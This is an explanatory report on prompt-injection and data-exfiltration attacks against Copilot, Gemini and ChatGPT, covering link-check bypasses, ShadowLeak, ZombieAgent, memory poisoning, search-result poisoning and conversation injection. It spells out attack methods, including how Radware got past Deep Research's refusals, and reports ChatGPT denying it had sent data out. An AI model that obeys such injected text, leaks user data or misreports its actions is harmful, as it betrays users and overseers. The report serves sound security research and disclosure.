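*SearchLeak* (2026), from the security firm Varonis, describes a second leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot after EchoLeak was fixed. This one went through Bing, another site on Copilot's list. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, and Copilot treated the search request in the link as an instruction. It then found an email and put the subject line, which might contain a security code, into an image address.

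Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any HTML in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but it ran only once an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing's search-by-image service, which fetches a picture from any address it receives, and Bing's server sent the subject line to the attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

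Bing's domains were on the list Aim Labs had published a year earlier, so Microsoft's July 2025 statement that it protects against whole classes of leak was too optimistic, at least for this product. The main Bing domain was also one of the four that Microsoft allowed in its original Bing Chat fix. If the image search already worked this way in 2023, that fix had the same gap, although no published attack on Bing Chat seems to have used it.

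### What Checkmarx found in Copilot Chat and Gemini

Microsoft rejected at least one report of this kind. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes an October 2025 test on Copilot Chat in a development environment. An attacker's article made the assistant put an access key, which Checkmarx had already revoked, into an image URL. No image appeared, but the request reached the attacker's server. Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability, because the attack required several non-default user actions, did not work reliably across environments and triggered warnings.

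Checkmarx, which sells tools for securing software, published only one recorded demonstration, which isn't enough to judge how reliably the attack works. The demonstration does show that the image leak was still possible in a Microsoft product more than two years after the Bing repair. The Bing repair may still have worked, because a policy on one website doesn't protect a different program.

Gemini was better protected against leaks through images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) states that Gemini does not display images from external URLs and is therefore not affected by EchoLeak. The security company Tenable tested Gemini in 2025 and also found that it filtered or restricted images, so Tenable looked for a leak through Gemini's browsing tool instead. The introduction to Checkmarx's article lists both Gemini and Copilot Chat as vulnerable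 to leaks through images, but the body of the article reports that Gemini blocked them.

Checkmarx found that Gemini would still show a link with stolen data in its address. Google removes links that its Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious, but Checkmarx pointed out that the service would not yet flag an attacker's newly registered domain. Google closed the report after four days, saying that a fix was not feasible and that the risk was not severe enough to track as a security flaw. The user has to click the link for the data to leak, but the link appears in an answer from an assistant the user trusts.

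Google's statement covered the Gemini app and Gemini in Google Workspace, but not Gemini Enterprise, which companies use to search their own documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes an attack by Noma Security in which an image tag in an answer carried company data to the attacker. Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, the month of Google's statement, and SC Media wrote that Noma and Google had resolved it by November.

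### When a list of permitted domains works

Where a policy listed the domains from which a browser could load pictures, the attackers found a permitted domain that would store the data or pass it on. None of these attacks made a browser load a picture from an unlisted domain. A list therefore works if no service on any permitted domain will store or pass on data for a stranger. That is reasonable to expect of a server that holds only a company's own pictures, but much harder to guarantee for all of google.com or sharepoint.com, where many teams run services and customers can add their own.

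An allowed service can leak data even if it isn't a programming tool like Apps Script. Willison describes a January 2026 leak from Superhuman, an email program whose policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and saves answers included in a web address, so an injection could make the program submit the contents of a user's emails to an attacker's form. Companies also have to keep their lists of allowed domains up to date. Salesforce's policy for its Agentforce assistant included a domain whose registration had expired, and in 2025 researchers from Noma bought it and received customers' data there.

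An open redirect is less of a danger to this kind of policy, because the browser checks every step of the redirect. It can still get past a filter that checks only the first domain in a link, and it can help an attacker if a server, rather than the user's browser, follows the redirect.

Varonis advises companies to treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible leak. Removing these domains from the list is less restrictive than dropping images altogether, as Google did in Generative AI Studio, but it protects only the page that sends the policy. In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. An injection could make the agent send an email containing images with stolen data in their URLs, and the data leaked when the user opened the message.

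## ChatGPT's link check and how it was bypassed, 2023–2026

ChatGPT had the same image leak as Bing Chat, and Rehberger reported it to Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat within about two months. OpenAI took until December, when it began checking each image's URL just before ChatGPT displayed the image, rather than sending the browser a list of permitted domains. OpenAI has revised this link check several times since, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

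### The first version, December 2023

OpenAI had no bug bounty programme in early 2023, so Rehberger reported the problem by email. He later recalled on Embrace The Red that OpenAI had shown little interest in fixing it. In November he tried again with a more alarming example. He built a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that its maker can share, which played tic-tac-toe with users while sending their conversation to his server. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*, he reported the GPT on 13 November, and OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable". After OpenAI did not answer two more inquiries, he published a video of the attack.

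The check appeared in ChatGPT's web app in December, one day after Rehberger demonstrated the leak live. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the parts of it he could observe. Before displaying an image in a reply, the web app sent the image's URL to an OpenAI service named url_safe, which returned "true" or "false". If it returned "false", the app left the image out, so the browser never contacted the image's server. Rehberger tried a URL on his own site with an email address attached as the stolen data, and url_safe rejected it.

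Willison (2023), in a link post, found the design a bit weird, since OpenAI could have blocked all images from other sites. Checking each address individually let ChatGPT show images from anywhere on the web, which a short list of allowed domains would have prevented. But OpenAI kept its rule on its own servers, so outsiders could only submit addresses and try to work out the rule from the answers, whereas anyone can read a Content Security Policy in the browser.

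On the first morning, Rehberger submitted 36 image addresses on his site, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed the check. He could find no reason why the image for "a" passed and the one for "d" did not. He then had ChatGPT send the word "hi" to his server by loading the image for "h" followed by the image for "i". One of his guesses was that OpenAI checked whether each address was already in Bing's index. Two years later, OpenAI adopted a similar rule using its own index.

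Each ChatGPT app had to run the check itself by calling url_safe before loading an image. The web app did this, but the iPhone app did not and remained open to the original attack. Rehberger assumed that the same was true on Android, and he later found that the Mac app lacked the check too. He suggested running it on OpenAI's servers, which would have protected all the apps at once, but he thought OpenAI might have put it in the apps so that they could display replies as they arrived.

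### Why an unchanged address can carry information

In the "hi" test, Rehberger prepared every address in advance and worked out the word by seeing which ones ChatGPT requested. ChatGPT used these addresses unchanged, whereas in the earlier image leaks the assistant added stolen text to the end of an address.

The amount of information in such a choice is easy to calculate. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so eight equally likely possibilities take three bits to tell apart. If an attacker has prepared N addresses and the assistant requests one of them, the request conveys at most

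log₂ N bits

One request to any of 36 addresses can carry about 5.2 bits, enough for one letter or digit. With 1,000 addresses, it can carry about 10 bits. An attacker who wants a six-digit login code needs the assistant to make six requests if there is one address for each digit from 0 to 9. Two requests are enough if there are 1,000 addresses, one for each number from 000 to 999.

The first version of url_safe was weaker than its results suggest. It rejected 27 of 36 addresses, but the nine that worked give 81 ordered pairs. An attacker could in principle assign a pair to each of the 36 characters and spell anything with two requests per character. Rehberger didn't try this, and the model would have had to follow the code without mistakes.

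A request to a single address can reveal a fact about the user even if the address contains no private data. For example, a stranger could post a comment telling the assistant to load a certain picture only if the user is planning a surprise party. The stranger would learn about the party when the assistant requests the picture.

Spelling out longer secrets is slow and can go wrong. Rehberger noted that requests may arrive out of order and that a browser caches images it has already loaded, so the second "l" in "hello" might never reach the attacker's server. He suggested that OpenAI limit each reply to one or a few images, which would make long messages harder to send but still allow short ones.

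### Trusted domains with logs that anyone could read

Attackers did not need to spell out data if url_safe trusted the whole domain. Rehberger found that it accepted some domains with any text added to the address. He reported several of these bypasses to OpenAI in October 2024 and presented them that year at Black Hat Europe, a security conference.

Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes what an attacker needs: a site that url_safe accepts, a way to send it data in an ordinary page request, and access to a record of those requests. Microsoft's cloud storage met all three conditions. Any customer can open a storage account with an address under windows.net and read a log of every request to it. Rehberger opened one and planted instructions in a PDF. When a user gave the file to ChatGPT, the reply included an image whose address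 pointed to his storage account and contained the stolen text. He found a second suitable domain, apache.org, which belongs to the Apache Software Foundation. He had used the same weakness against Bard's domain list in 2023.

The bypass became more harmful while it went unfixed, because ChatGPT was gaining access to more private data. By 2025, ChatGPT was adding material from the user's recent conversations to the context of new ones. An attacker could therefore use a poisoned document to obtain things the user had said in earlier chats, as well as the memories ChatGPT had stored about them. Rehberger's demonstration extracted the recent chat history.

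Rehberger published the attack in August 2025, ten months after reporting the bypass. He had repeatedly asked OpenAI for an update during the previous month and received none, so he left the injection text out of the post. He also asked OpenAI to publish the list of trusted domains and to let business customers set their own. OpenAI tightened url_safe around this time. In 2026, Rehberger wrote that the change had stopped the attacks he had shown at Black Hat and in his August posts.

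### One Bing link for each letter

Tenable, the security company that had also tested Gemini, found that bing.com was another domain ChatGPT trusted. Each Bing search result links to a fixed tracking address on bing.com, which forwards the browser to the listed site. ChatGPT would therefore accept a bing.com address for any page in Bing's index, including pages that an attacker had put there.

These tracking addresses cannot be altered, so Tenable could not attach stolen text to one. Its researchers instead had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet and collected the tracking addresses, according to Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025). ChatGPT could then send the word "hello" by displaying five images in order. The method combined Rehberger's one-address-per-letter trick with a trusted domain, so all the letters passed the link check. Only nine of his 36 addresses had passed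 in 2023.

Tenable's results suggest that url_safe checked only the first address, whereas a Content Security Policy also checks where that address redirects. The tests also suggested that its decision depended on the domain, the subdomain, any added parameters and the conversation. url_safe covered ordinary links too, so the Bing addresses could also send users to a phishing page.

Tenable reported the bypass on 10 December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged the report the same day. According to the timeline in Tenable's advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, Tenable then asked for updates six times up to 4 March 2025. The only response it records is that OpenAI added another person to the email thread in January. The advisory rates the flaw as medium and describes it as unresolved. Tenable says it learned of Rehberger's similar findings only after sending its own report.

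It is not clear when this bypass stopped working. By November 2025 OpenAI had worked with Tenable to fix some of the flaws Tenable had found, but Tenable wrote that several attacks still worked in ChatGPT 5, including one that sent out private data through images using the Bing addresses. Tenable does not date its tests, so they may have taken place before OpenAI tightened the check in August 2025, the month ChatGPT 5 came out.

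### ShadowLeak: a leak from OpenAI's own servers

The link check covered what ChatGPT displayed on the user's screen. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. The sources can include the user's Gmail if the user connects it. Deep Research opens web pages from OpenAI's computers, so it can send data to a stranger without displaying anything.

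*ShadowLeak* (2025) describes how researchers at Radware, a security firm, exploited this. The restructuring email they used, which OpenAI later reproduced, told the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox and look that person up on a supposed employee page, which was on the attacker's server. To open the page, the agent had to put the name and home address into the URL. The user only had to ask Deep Research for a report on the day's emails.

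Radware's first attempts failed. The agent refused to send personal details to an outside address, even when the email said the user had asked for this. In some tests it treated the web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Radware made progress by naming the agent's browsing tool and telling the agent to retry after failures, as if the connection were poor. Even then, the agent sometimes opened the page without including the employee's details.

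The attack got past the last obstacle when the email asked the agent to convert the details to Base64 first, supposedly to protect them. The researchers believe that the model encoded the data before passing the request to the software that opens pages, so that software received only a harmless-looking string of characters. This is a reasonable inference, but they had no access to OpenAI's code to confirm it. They could read parts of the agent's reasoning, which helped them see where each attempt had failed.

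Radware reports that the final version worked in 100% of repeated tests but doesn't give the number of tests. OpenAI put the success rate at half. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Radware had several variants of the email and published only one, and the two companies may have tested different versions of ChatGPT.

This kind of leak is harder for a victim's employer to notice, because a company can monitor traffic from its employees' computers but the request to the attacker came from OpenAI. A Content Security Policy could not have blocked the request either. Radware sells protection for AI agents and so has a reason to stress these points, but both follow from where the request began.

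Radware also found no equivalent of url_safe for the addresses that Deep Research could open. The agent often didn't comply with injected instructions, but no fixed rule limited where it could send data. OpenAI had apparently launched Deep Research, which reached the web in a new way, without the protection it had added to the chat window fourteen months earlier.

The researchers reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling them, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to The Record that the company had received the report (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). Radware told the publication it had not seen anyone use the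 attack against real victims.

### ZombieAgent and the ready-made addresses

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as received but would not add anything to it, even when instructed to. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes this restriction as the response to attacks like ShadowLeak. The restriction stopped the reported attack and any rewording of it, because every version required the agent to put a name into an address.

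The restriction did not stop ChatGPT from choosing which of several addresses to open. On 26 September 2025, less than two months after the ShadowLeak fix, the Radware researcher Zvika Babo reported an attack that used this gap. Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026) describes an email containing a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and another for a space. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the email, found the information the attacker wanted, and opened the matching addresses one by one to spell it out.

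Babo also dealt with the problem of order. He prepared a separate address for each character in each position, so that an "a" in first place and an "a" in fifth place used different ones. For a block of b characters this requires

26b + 10b = 36b addresses

not counting spaces, or 360 addresses for a block of ten. The attacker can then put the characters in order however the requests arrive. The numbering should also solve the problem of the missing "l" in "hello", since the two l's no longer share an address.

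OpenAI could have anticipated this. Rehberger had published the one-address-per-letter trick on the day he found url_safe in 2023, and Tenable had used that trick in its Bing attack. A rule against altering addresses works only if the data has to be in the address, and the "hi" test had already shown that it doesn't.

ZombieAgent could also keep working after the first theft. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat where it had already used connected accounts such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and Gmail afterwards. Babo used a shared file to plant a command in ChatGPT's memory to find an email with a certain subject before every answer and follow the instructions in it. ChatGPT would not open an attacker's address stored in memory, so Babo put the addresses in the email.

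In another version, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the user's inbox and spelled them out to the attacker's server, which sent the same malicious email to each address. This resembles the email worm that Greshake and colleagues predicted in 2023. But ChatGPT did not send those emails itself, so the attack needed the attacker's server to spread, and OpenAI or an email provider could try to block that server.

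Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware published its account on 8 January 2026 without explaining how the fix worked. Three weeks later OpenAI announced a stricter rule for links, which was probably the December fix or an extension of it.

### The rule OpenAI published in January 2026

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI published *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, by Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell, together with a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. This was the first full public explanation of how ChatGPT decides whether an address is safe. In March, OpenAI called the check Safe Url.

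The rule relies on a web index built by a crawler, which visits public pages as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, ChatGPT can load the page or picture. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The user can then inspect the address and decide whether to open it.

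The reason for the rule is that an address the crawler found on the public web, independently of a conversation, is very unlikely to contain text from that conversation. For example, the index might include the address of a stranger's picture, but it almost certainly would not include the same address with "surprise party for Ines Saturday" added to the end, so ChatGPT would not load the longer address without asking.

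This is a better test than a domain's reputation. It would stop both ShadowLeak and Rehberger's attack through windows.net, because each address with stolen text on the end would be new, whoever owned the domain. In principle, it also covers the services used to bypass the domain lists of Bard and Microsoft 365 Copilot, since those attacks also needed an address that carried the data.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not using a list of trusted sites. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, as Bing's tracking links do. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless pages, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them. The index reduces the number of these warnings, but new pages and pages that the crawler cannot reach will still trigger them. The protection then depends on the user reading the warning.

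OpenAI promises only that the rule prevents the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. The company does not promise that a page is truthful or free of injections, and it describes the check as one layer among several.

Data can still leak through a choice between indexed addresses. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper, according to Embrace The Red. Anyone with a moderately large website probably has 36 pages in the index already, and an injection could assign a letter or digit to each. Rehberger notes that an attacker could also prepare thousands of addresses, each standing for a whole word. The index makes this attack slower to set up than ZombieAgent, which could use brand new addresses. But Tenable had already got its own test sites into the search results that ChatGPT uses, so a patient attacker could presumably do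 the same.

Rehberger proposes that OpenAI cache each response for a few minutes, or prevent the agent from opening the same address twice in one session. Either measure would interfere with an attack that uses one address per character, because common letters soon repeat. An attacker could get around both by using a different set of addresses for each position in the message, but a message of 100 letters and digits would then need 3,600 indexed pages. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already had such a measure in place.

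He was more concerned that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the check and might release a feature without it. The phone apps in 2023 and Deep Research in 2025 support this concern.

### Leaks that the rule did not cover

Another leak in early 2026 used domain-name lookups instead of opening a web address. ChatGPT can run programs in a container, a closed environment on OpenAI's servers that is supposed to have no internet connection. Researchers at the security firm Check Point found that the container could still look up domain names, which let them send data out much as Trail of Bits did with its made-up Wikipedia subdomain. The test file described in Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* was a PDF of a patient's laboratory results. ChatGPT sent out personal details from it and then, when asked, denied having sent anything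 to a third party.

OpenAI fixed this leak on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March. The user had to paste the attacker's prompt into the chat, as in Samoilenko's clipboard attack, so this was not an injection from a page that ChatGPT had read. Check Point suggested that an attacker could spread the prompt as a productivity tip. The lookup was made by a program in the container, so even a stricter check on web addresses would not have covered it.

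### ChatGPhish and OpenAI's reply

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, seems at first to show that the January rule had failed. Permiso, which sells software for protecting user accounts and AI agents, added instructions to a page on the code-hosting site GitHub. A researcher opened the page in Firefox and used the browser's menu to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the page accurately, then added a false security alert about a new device on the user's account, with a link to a site Permiso had chosen. The attack also worked with a page on Permiso's own website.

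Other versions showed an image instead. One was a QR code that, if scanned, would open a page on the user's phone, away from any protection on their computer. Another used a shortened web address. Permiso says ChatGPT loaded the images automatically, and that the image server recorded the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time.

This is much less than the earlier attacks obtained. The image addresses were fixed, and Permiso did not extract any text from the conversation or the user's memories. The attacker could learn that someone had summarised the page, and perhaps from which network, if the user's own browser fetched the image. Permiso is not entirely consistent about whether the browser or ChatGPT's software made the request. The false alert is the more serious result, because a user has little reason to suspect that a stranger wrote part of ChatGPT's answer.

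The demonstration did not break OpenAI's guarantee, because no private data left in a web address. It is less clear whether the rule itself worked. ChatGPT should load an image automatically only if its address is in the index, and the address of a QR code that a researcher has just put in a storage account is unlikely to be there. Permiso's report does not mention the link check or say whether the addresses had been public for long.

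One possible explanation is how the page reached ChatGPT. Permiso writes that Firefox passed the page's content to ChatGPT for the summary. Rehberger believes ChatGPT treats any address in a user's message as safe for the rest of the chat, on the assumption that the user chose it. If the page arrived as part of the user's message, ChatGPT may have treated every address on it as safe. Neither Permiso nor OpenAI has confirmed this. If it is correct, the consequences go beyond phishing, because a page could supply a whole alphabet of addresses without waiting for a crawler.

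OpenAI did not accept the report as a new flaw. Permiso first submitted it on 29 April, under a title that claimed data theft and hostile code execution as well as phishing. The next day OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which was first classed as "Not Applicable" and then as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May, and its timeline lists no reply or fix before publication. The duplicate label means that someone else had already reported the issue, but it does not show whether OpenAI considered that earlier report valid.

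A test from August 2026 is more favourable to ChatGPT. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether injections could make AI agents leak a secret in their context, such as an access key. In the experiments that compared wordings, plain instructions to send the secret failed. Instructions reworded to look like part of the task succeeded 31.9% of the time when the agent had a confidentiality policy and 38.1% without one, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers called an OpenAI model directly, as software developers do, it leaked the secret 100% of the time in the worst case, but the ChatGPT product did not leak it in any of 48 valid trials.

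The contrast suggests that something in the product was protecting users, but the researchers could not see inside ChatGPT and did not claim to know what it was. Possible explanations include the link check and OpenAI's instructions to the model. Zero leaks in 48 independent trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

The same researchers tested two defences whose workings they could inspect. Separating the part of the agent that reads untrusted text from the part that plans and acts stopped the leaks while preserving 90% of the agent's usefulness. A fixed list of permitted destinations also stopped every attack, whatever encoding the attacker used, but blocked legitimate requests to other sites. OpenAI had rejected such a list for ChatGPT partly for that reason.

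## Attacks through ChatGPT's search and memory

OpenAI built the link check to stop data from leaving ChatGPT. The check did not limit how an attacker's instructions could get in or how long they lasted. In most of the early attacks, the user had to give the assistant the attacker's page, file or text, and the instructions stopped working when the chat ended. During 2024 and 2025, researchers found ways to reach users who had only asked ChatGPT a question, and to save instructions in its memory so that they still worked in later chats.

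### How a stranger can write to ChatGPT's memory

In 2024 OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT and switched it on by default. If a user mentions liking cookies, the model can call a tool named "bio" to save this as a short note, and the chat shows "Memory updated". The software adds the saved notes to the standing instructions at the start of every new chat. If an attacker plants a note, the model receives it alongside OpenAI's own instructions, and it looks like something the user wanted saved.

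Rehberger describes testing three ways of planting such a note in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*. When he referred to a Google document in a chat, every bullet point in the document became a memory. Instructions in an uploaded image also worked. Web pages were harder, because ChatGPT read his page but did not call the memory tool. He suspected that OpenAI was using a second model to look for instructions. He then had the page ask for a picture first and a memory second, which worked, though not every time. He reported soon afterwards, in Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, that a page could add memories, or erase all of them, close to 100% of the time.

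Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that it was a security problem because a stranger could change data stored in the user's account and affect all later conversations. His objection seems right, since OpenAI's label would suit a chatbot that gives a wrong or offensive answer, and this method could also delete everything ChatGPT had saved.

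### SpAIware

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined a planted memory with the image leak he had first reported in 2023. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. When the user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page, the page made it save an instruction to add an image, which could be invisible, to every future reply, with the conversation in the image's address. The Mac app did not yet run the link check, so it loaded the images. From then on, the attacker's server received whatever the user typed and ChatGPT answered, even in new chats.

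The earlier image leaks each exposed one conversation. With SpAIware, a victim who opened the page once might have their conversations leaked for months, until they found and deleted the false memory. The main warning was the "Memory updated" notice, which appeared only after ChatGPT had saved the memory.

The injection text stopped working in July, but Rehberger found another that worked. OpenAI fixed the leak in September with version 1.2024.247 of the app, and he presented the attack at a conference on 20 September.

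The fix covered only the images. A web page or document could still write to memory, as Rehberger pointed out at the time, so an attacker could plant false facts or wait for another way to get data out. Rehberger found another way within weeks and reported it in early October. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes the attack, which used a planted memory to instruct ChatGPT to fetch new commands from GitHub whenever the user started a chat. The link check didn't block these requests because it accepted GitHub's domain.

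ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already opened, so fetching the same address again would have returned the old instructions. Rehberger therefore stored a counter in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT raised it by one each time and opened the next numbered page. One instruction changed the user's name in memory. Another had ChatGPT draw a picture based on its memories, which by then included a false claim that the user was 102 years old. Rehberger extracted data through Microsoft storage logs, as he also did in his 2025 attack on chat history.

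Rehberger called this the beginning of a new kind of botnet, a network of hijacked machines that take orders from one controller. The mechanism he demonstrated is similar to a botnet's, but he didn't show that anyone could run such a network at scale. GitHub could have cut off the orders by deleting the pages. He advised OpenAI to ask users before saving a memory and to stop ChatGPT from using tools automatically once a chat contained outside text.

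### The Guardian's test of ChatGPT search

To plant a memory, an attacker still needed the victim to open the attacker's material in ChatGPT. Through search, an attacker could reach people who had never heard of the attacker's site. In a test published on 24 December 2024, *The Guardian* put hidden instructions on a fake page of camera reviews, according to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. ChatGPT praised the camera despite the negative reviews on the page.

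Hidden text could also sway ChatGPT's answer without containing any instruction, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions*. Such text, for example praise for a camera, is harder to defend against because a filter that looks for commands would not catch it. OpenAI could discard text that visitors cannot see, but a dishonest seller could then put the same praise in visible fake reviews.

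The Star (2025) adds that a security researcher reportedly got ChatGPT to return malicious code from websites. If the user ran the code, it could do more damage than a flattering review. Either attack would work only if ChatGPT chose the malicious page from its search results.

### A site that shows the attack only to ChatGPT

Tenable found a way to arrange this and reported it to OpenAI on 30 December, six days after *The Guardian*'s article. When a question needs current information, ChatGPT runs one or more searches and receives a list of sites with short extracts. If the extracts aren't enough to answer the question, it opens some of the pages. The list draws on Bing and OpenAI's own crawler.

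Tenable made websites about subjects so obscure that they had little competition. One was about the "LLM Ninjas", a name for Tenable's own team. A page containing only an injection would have had trouble getting into Bing's index, so the site sent the injection only to OpenAI's software and an ordinary page to everyone else, including Bing. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that OpenAI's software identified itself in the headers, the technical details sent with each page request.

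After OpenAI's crawler recorded the altered page, a user who asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas got an answer that followed Tenable's instructions. This was a zero-click attack, and a user who checked the source in a normal browser would have found nothing wrong.

Tenable stressed that hundreds of millions of people ask AI models questions that require a web search. The test doesn't show that an attacker could reach all of them. Ranking first in searches for the LLM Ninjas is easy, but a page about mortgage rates would have to compete with banks and newspapers. The method looks better suited to a narrow target, such as employees searching for unusual software.

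### Why a separate browsing model did not protect the user

In November 2025 Tenable published this attack with six other flaws and techniques under the name HackedGPT. The most instructive of them concerned a defence OpenAI had built into browsing. ChatGPT passed the job of opening pages to a second language model, which identified itself as SearchGPT. To test how separate the two models were, Tenable saved a memory that the user liked emojis in every answer. SearchGPT's replies did not reflect this preference, because it could not see the user's memories or the conversation.

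The idea behind this was sound. SearchGPT read the web pages and only ChatGPT had access to the user's private data, so neither model had both, in Willison's terms, private data and direct exposure to untrusted content. But SearchGPT still had to pass its findings to ChatGPT, and it did so in ordinary text.

Tenable used that text to carry instructions across. Applied to the soup recipe, the attack works as follows.

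1. A stranger leaves a comment under the recipe, addressed to the model that reads the page.
2. The user asks ChatGPT for a summary. SearchGPT reads the page and, as the comment requests, ends its summary with instructions for ChatGPT.
3. The summary appears in the conversation as part of the assistant's reply. No private data has leaked yet.
4. The user asks how many people the soup will feed. ChatGPT rereads the conversation to answer, finds the instructions in what appears to be its own earlier reply, and follows them.
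5. ChatGPT has the user's memories, so it can now spell out a private detail by displaying images.

For the last step, Tenable used the Bing links that passed OpenAI's link check. It called the technique "conversation injection" and described ChatGPT as, in effect, injecting itself. Greshake had achieved something similar in 2023 by ending his hidden paragraph with an imitation of Bing's private reasoning. Tenable needed no imitation because OpenAI's software put the attacker's words on the assistant's side of the conversation.

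The isolation failed because it controlled which data SearchGPT could read but not what it could write. Separating the component that reads untrusted text from the one that acts on it can still work, and it stopped the leaks in the *Framing Gap* experiments. But the reading component must not be able to pass on instructions that the acting component will follow, and a free-form summary can easily carry such instructions.

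A user reading the summary might have noticed the instructions at the end, so Tenable hid them using a bug in how ChatGPT's website displayed code blocks. The site did not show any text after the first word on a block's opening line, but the model still received it. A user would have found the text only by copying the reply and pasting it elsewhere.

### From a blog comment into memory

An instruction in SearchGPT's answer could also make ChatGPT save a memory. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes using this to plant memories and to steal existing ones. In the full demonstration, the planted memory made ChatGPT leak private information in every later reply, in any chat. The attack worked like SpAIware, but leaked data through the Bing links instead of the unprotected Mac app. It relied on a weakness OpenAI left in place in September 2024, when it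 fixed the leak but did not stop injected instructions from saving memories.

Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o and repeated some of it after OpenAI released GPT-5. The table shows which complete attacks Tenable demonstrated on each model.

| What the user did | Result | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a summary of a blog post | The summary ended with a phishing link from a comment | Shown | Shown |
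| Asked for a summary, then sent another message | Private data leaked through images | Not shown | Shown |
| Asked a question that led to Tenable's site | The answer followed the site's instructions | Shown | Shown |
| Triggered an injection, then kept using ChatGPT | A planted memory leaked data in every chat | Shown | Not shown |

An attack labeled "not shown" may still have worked. The leak on GPT-5 probably worked on GPT-4o too, since Tenable developed its methods on that model. It is less clear whether GPT-5 would have saved the malicious memory.

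The phishing attack was the simplest because it needed only SearchGPT. The model added a link to the end of its summary, and isolating it from the user's memories did not prevent this. Tenable ran the comment attacks on blogs it had set up. It suggested that criminals could post the same comments across popular news sites, which is plausible, although moderators would delete some of them.

### A link that submitted its own prompt

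Another HackedGPT flaw let an attacker hide a prompt in a link and have it run in the account of anyone who clicked, without ChatGPT having to read a web page. A ChatGPT address could include a question after the characters "?q=". Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that ChatGPT filled in the question and submitted it as soon as the page opened. The link could also select the model, switch on web search, or send ChatGPT to a page with a longer injection.

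This one-click attack bypassed any training that teaches a model to prefer the user's instructions to those on a page, because the attacker's prompt arrived as the user's own message. It was also easier to fix, since a web server can often identify where a request came from, while a model cannot reliably identify who wrote a sentence in its context. Browsers send a header called Sec-Fetch-Site, which indicates whether a request started on the same site, on another site or with the user, for example by typing the address.

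OpenAI made two attempts to fix the flaw. Tenable reported it on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI told Tenable on 30 April that a fix had reached all users. On 6 May Tenable found that the attack still worked, and two days later OpenAI asked for suggestions. On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI replied that it now used the header to decide whether to submit a prompt automatically and had improved the link check. Tenable lists these changes as the solution but does not describe testing them.

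Companies were meanwhile using such links for marketing, in "Summarize with AI" buttons that also asked an assistant to remember the company. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of advertising. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Some probably needed little technical skill, since Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, which provides ready-made code for adding these buttons to a website.

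Links to ChatGPT and other assistants could carry such prompts, but Microsoft did not report how often ChatGPT or any other assistant saved the memory. It noted that success varied between products and over time. OpenAI's header check may not help much against this attack, even if it works as intended. A user who clicks a button for a summary and finds a prompt waiting in ChatGPT will probably press Enter, especially if the request to remember the company comes at the end of a long line.

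### Which findings OpenAI fixed

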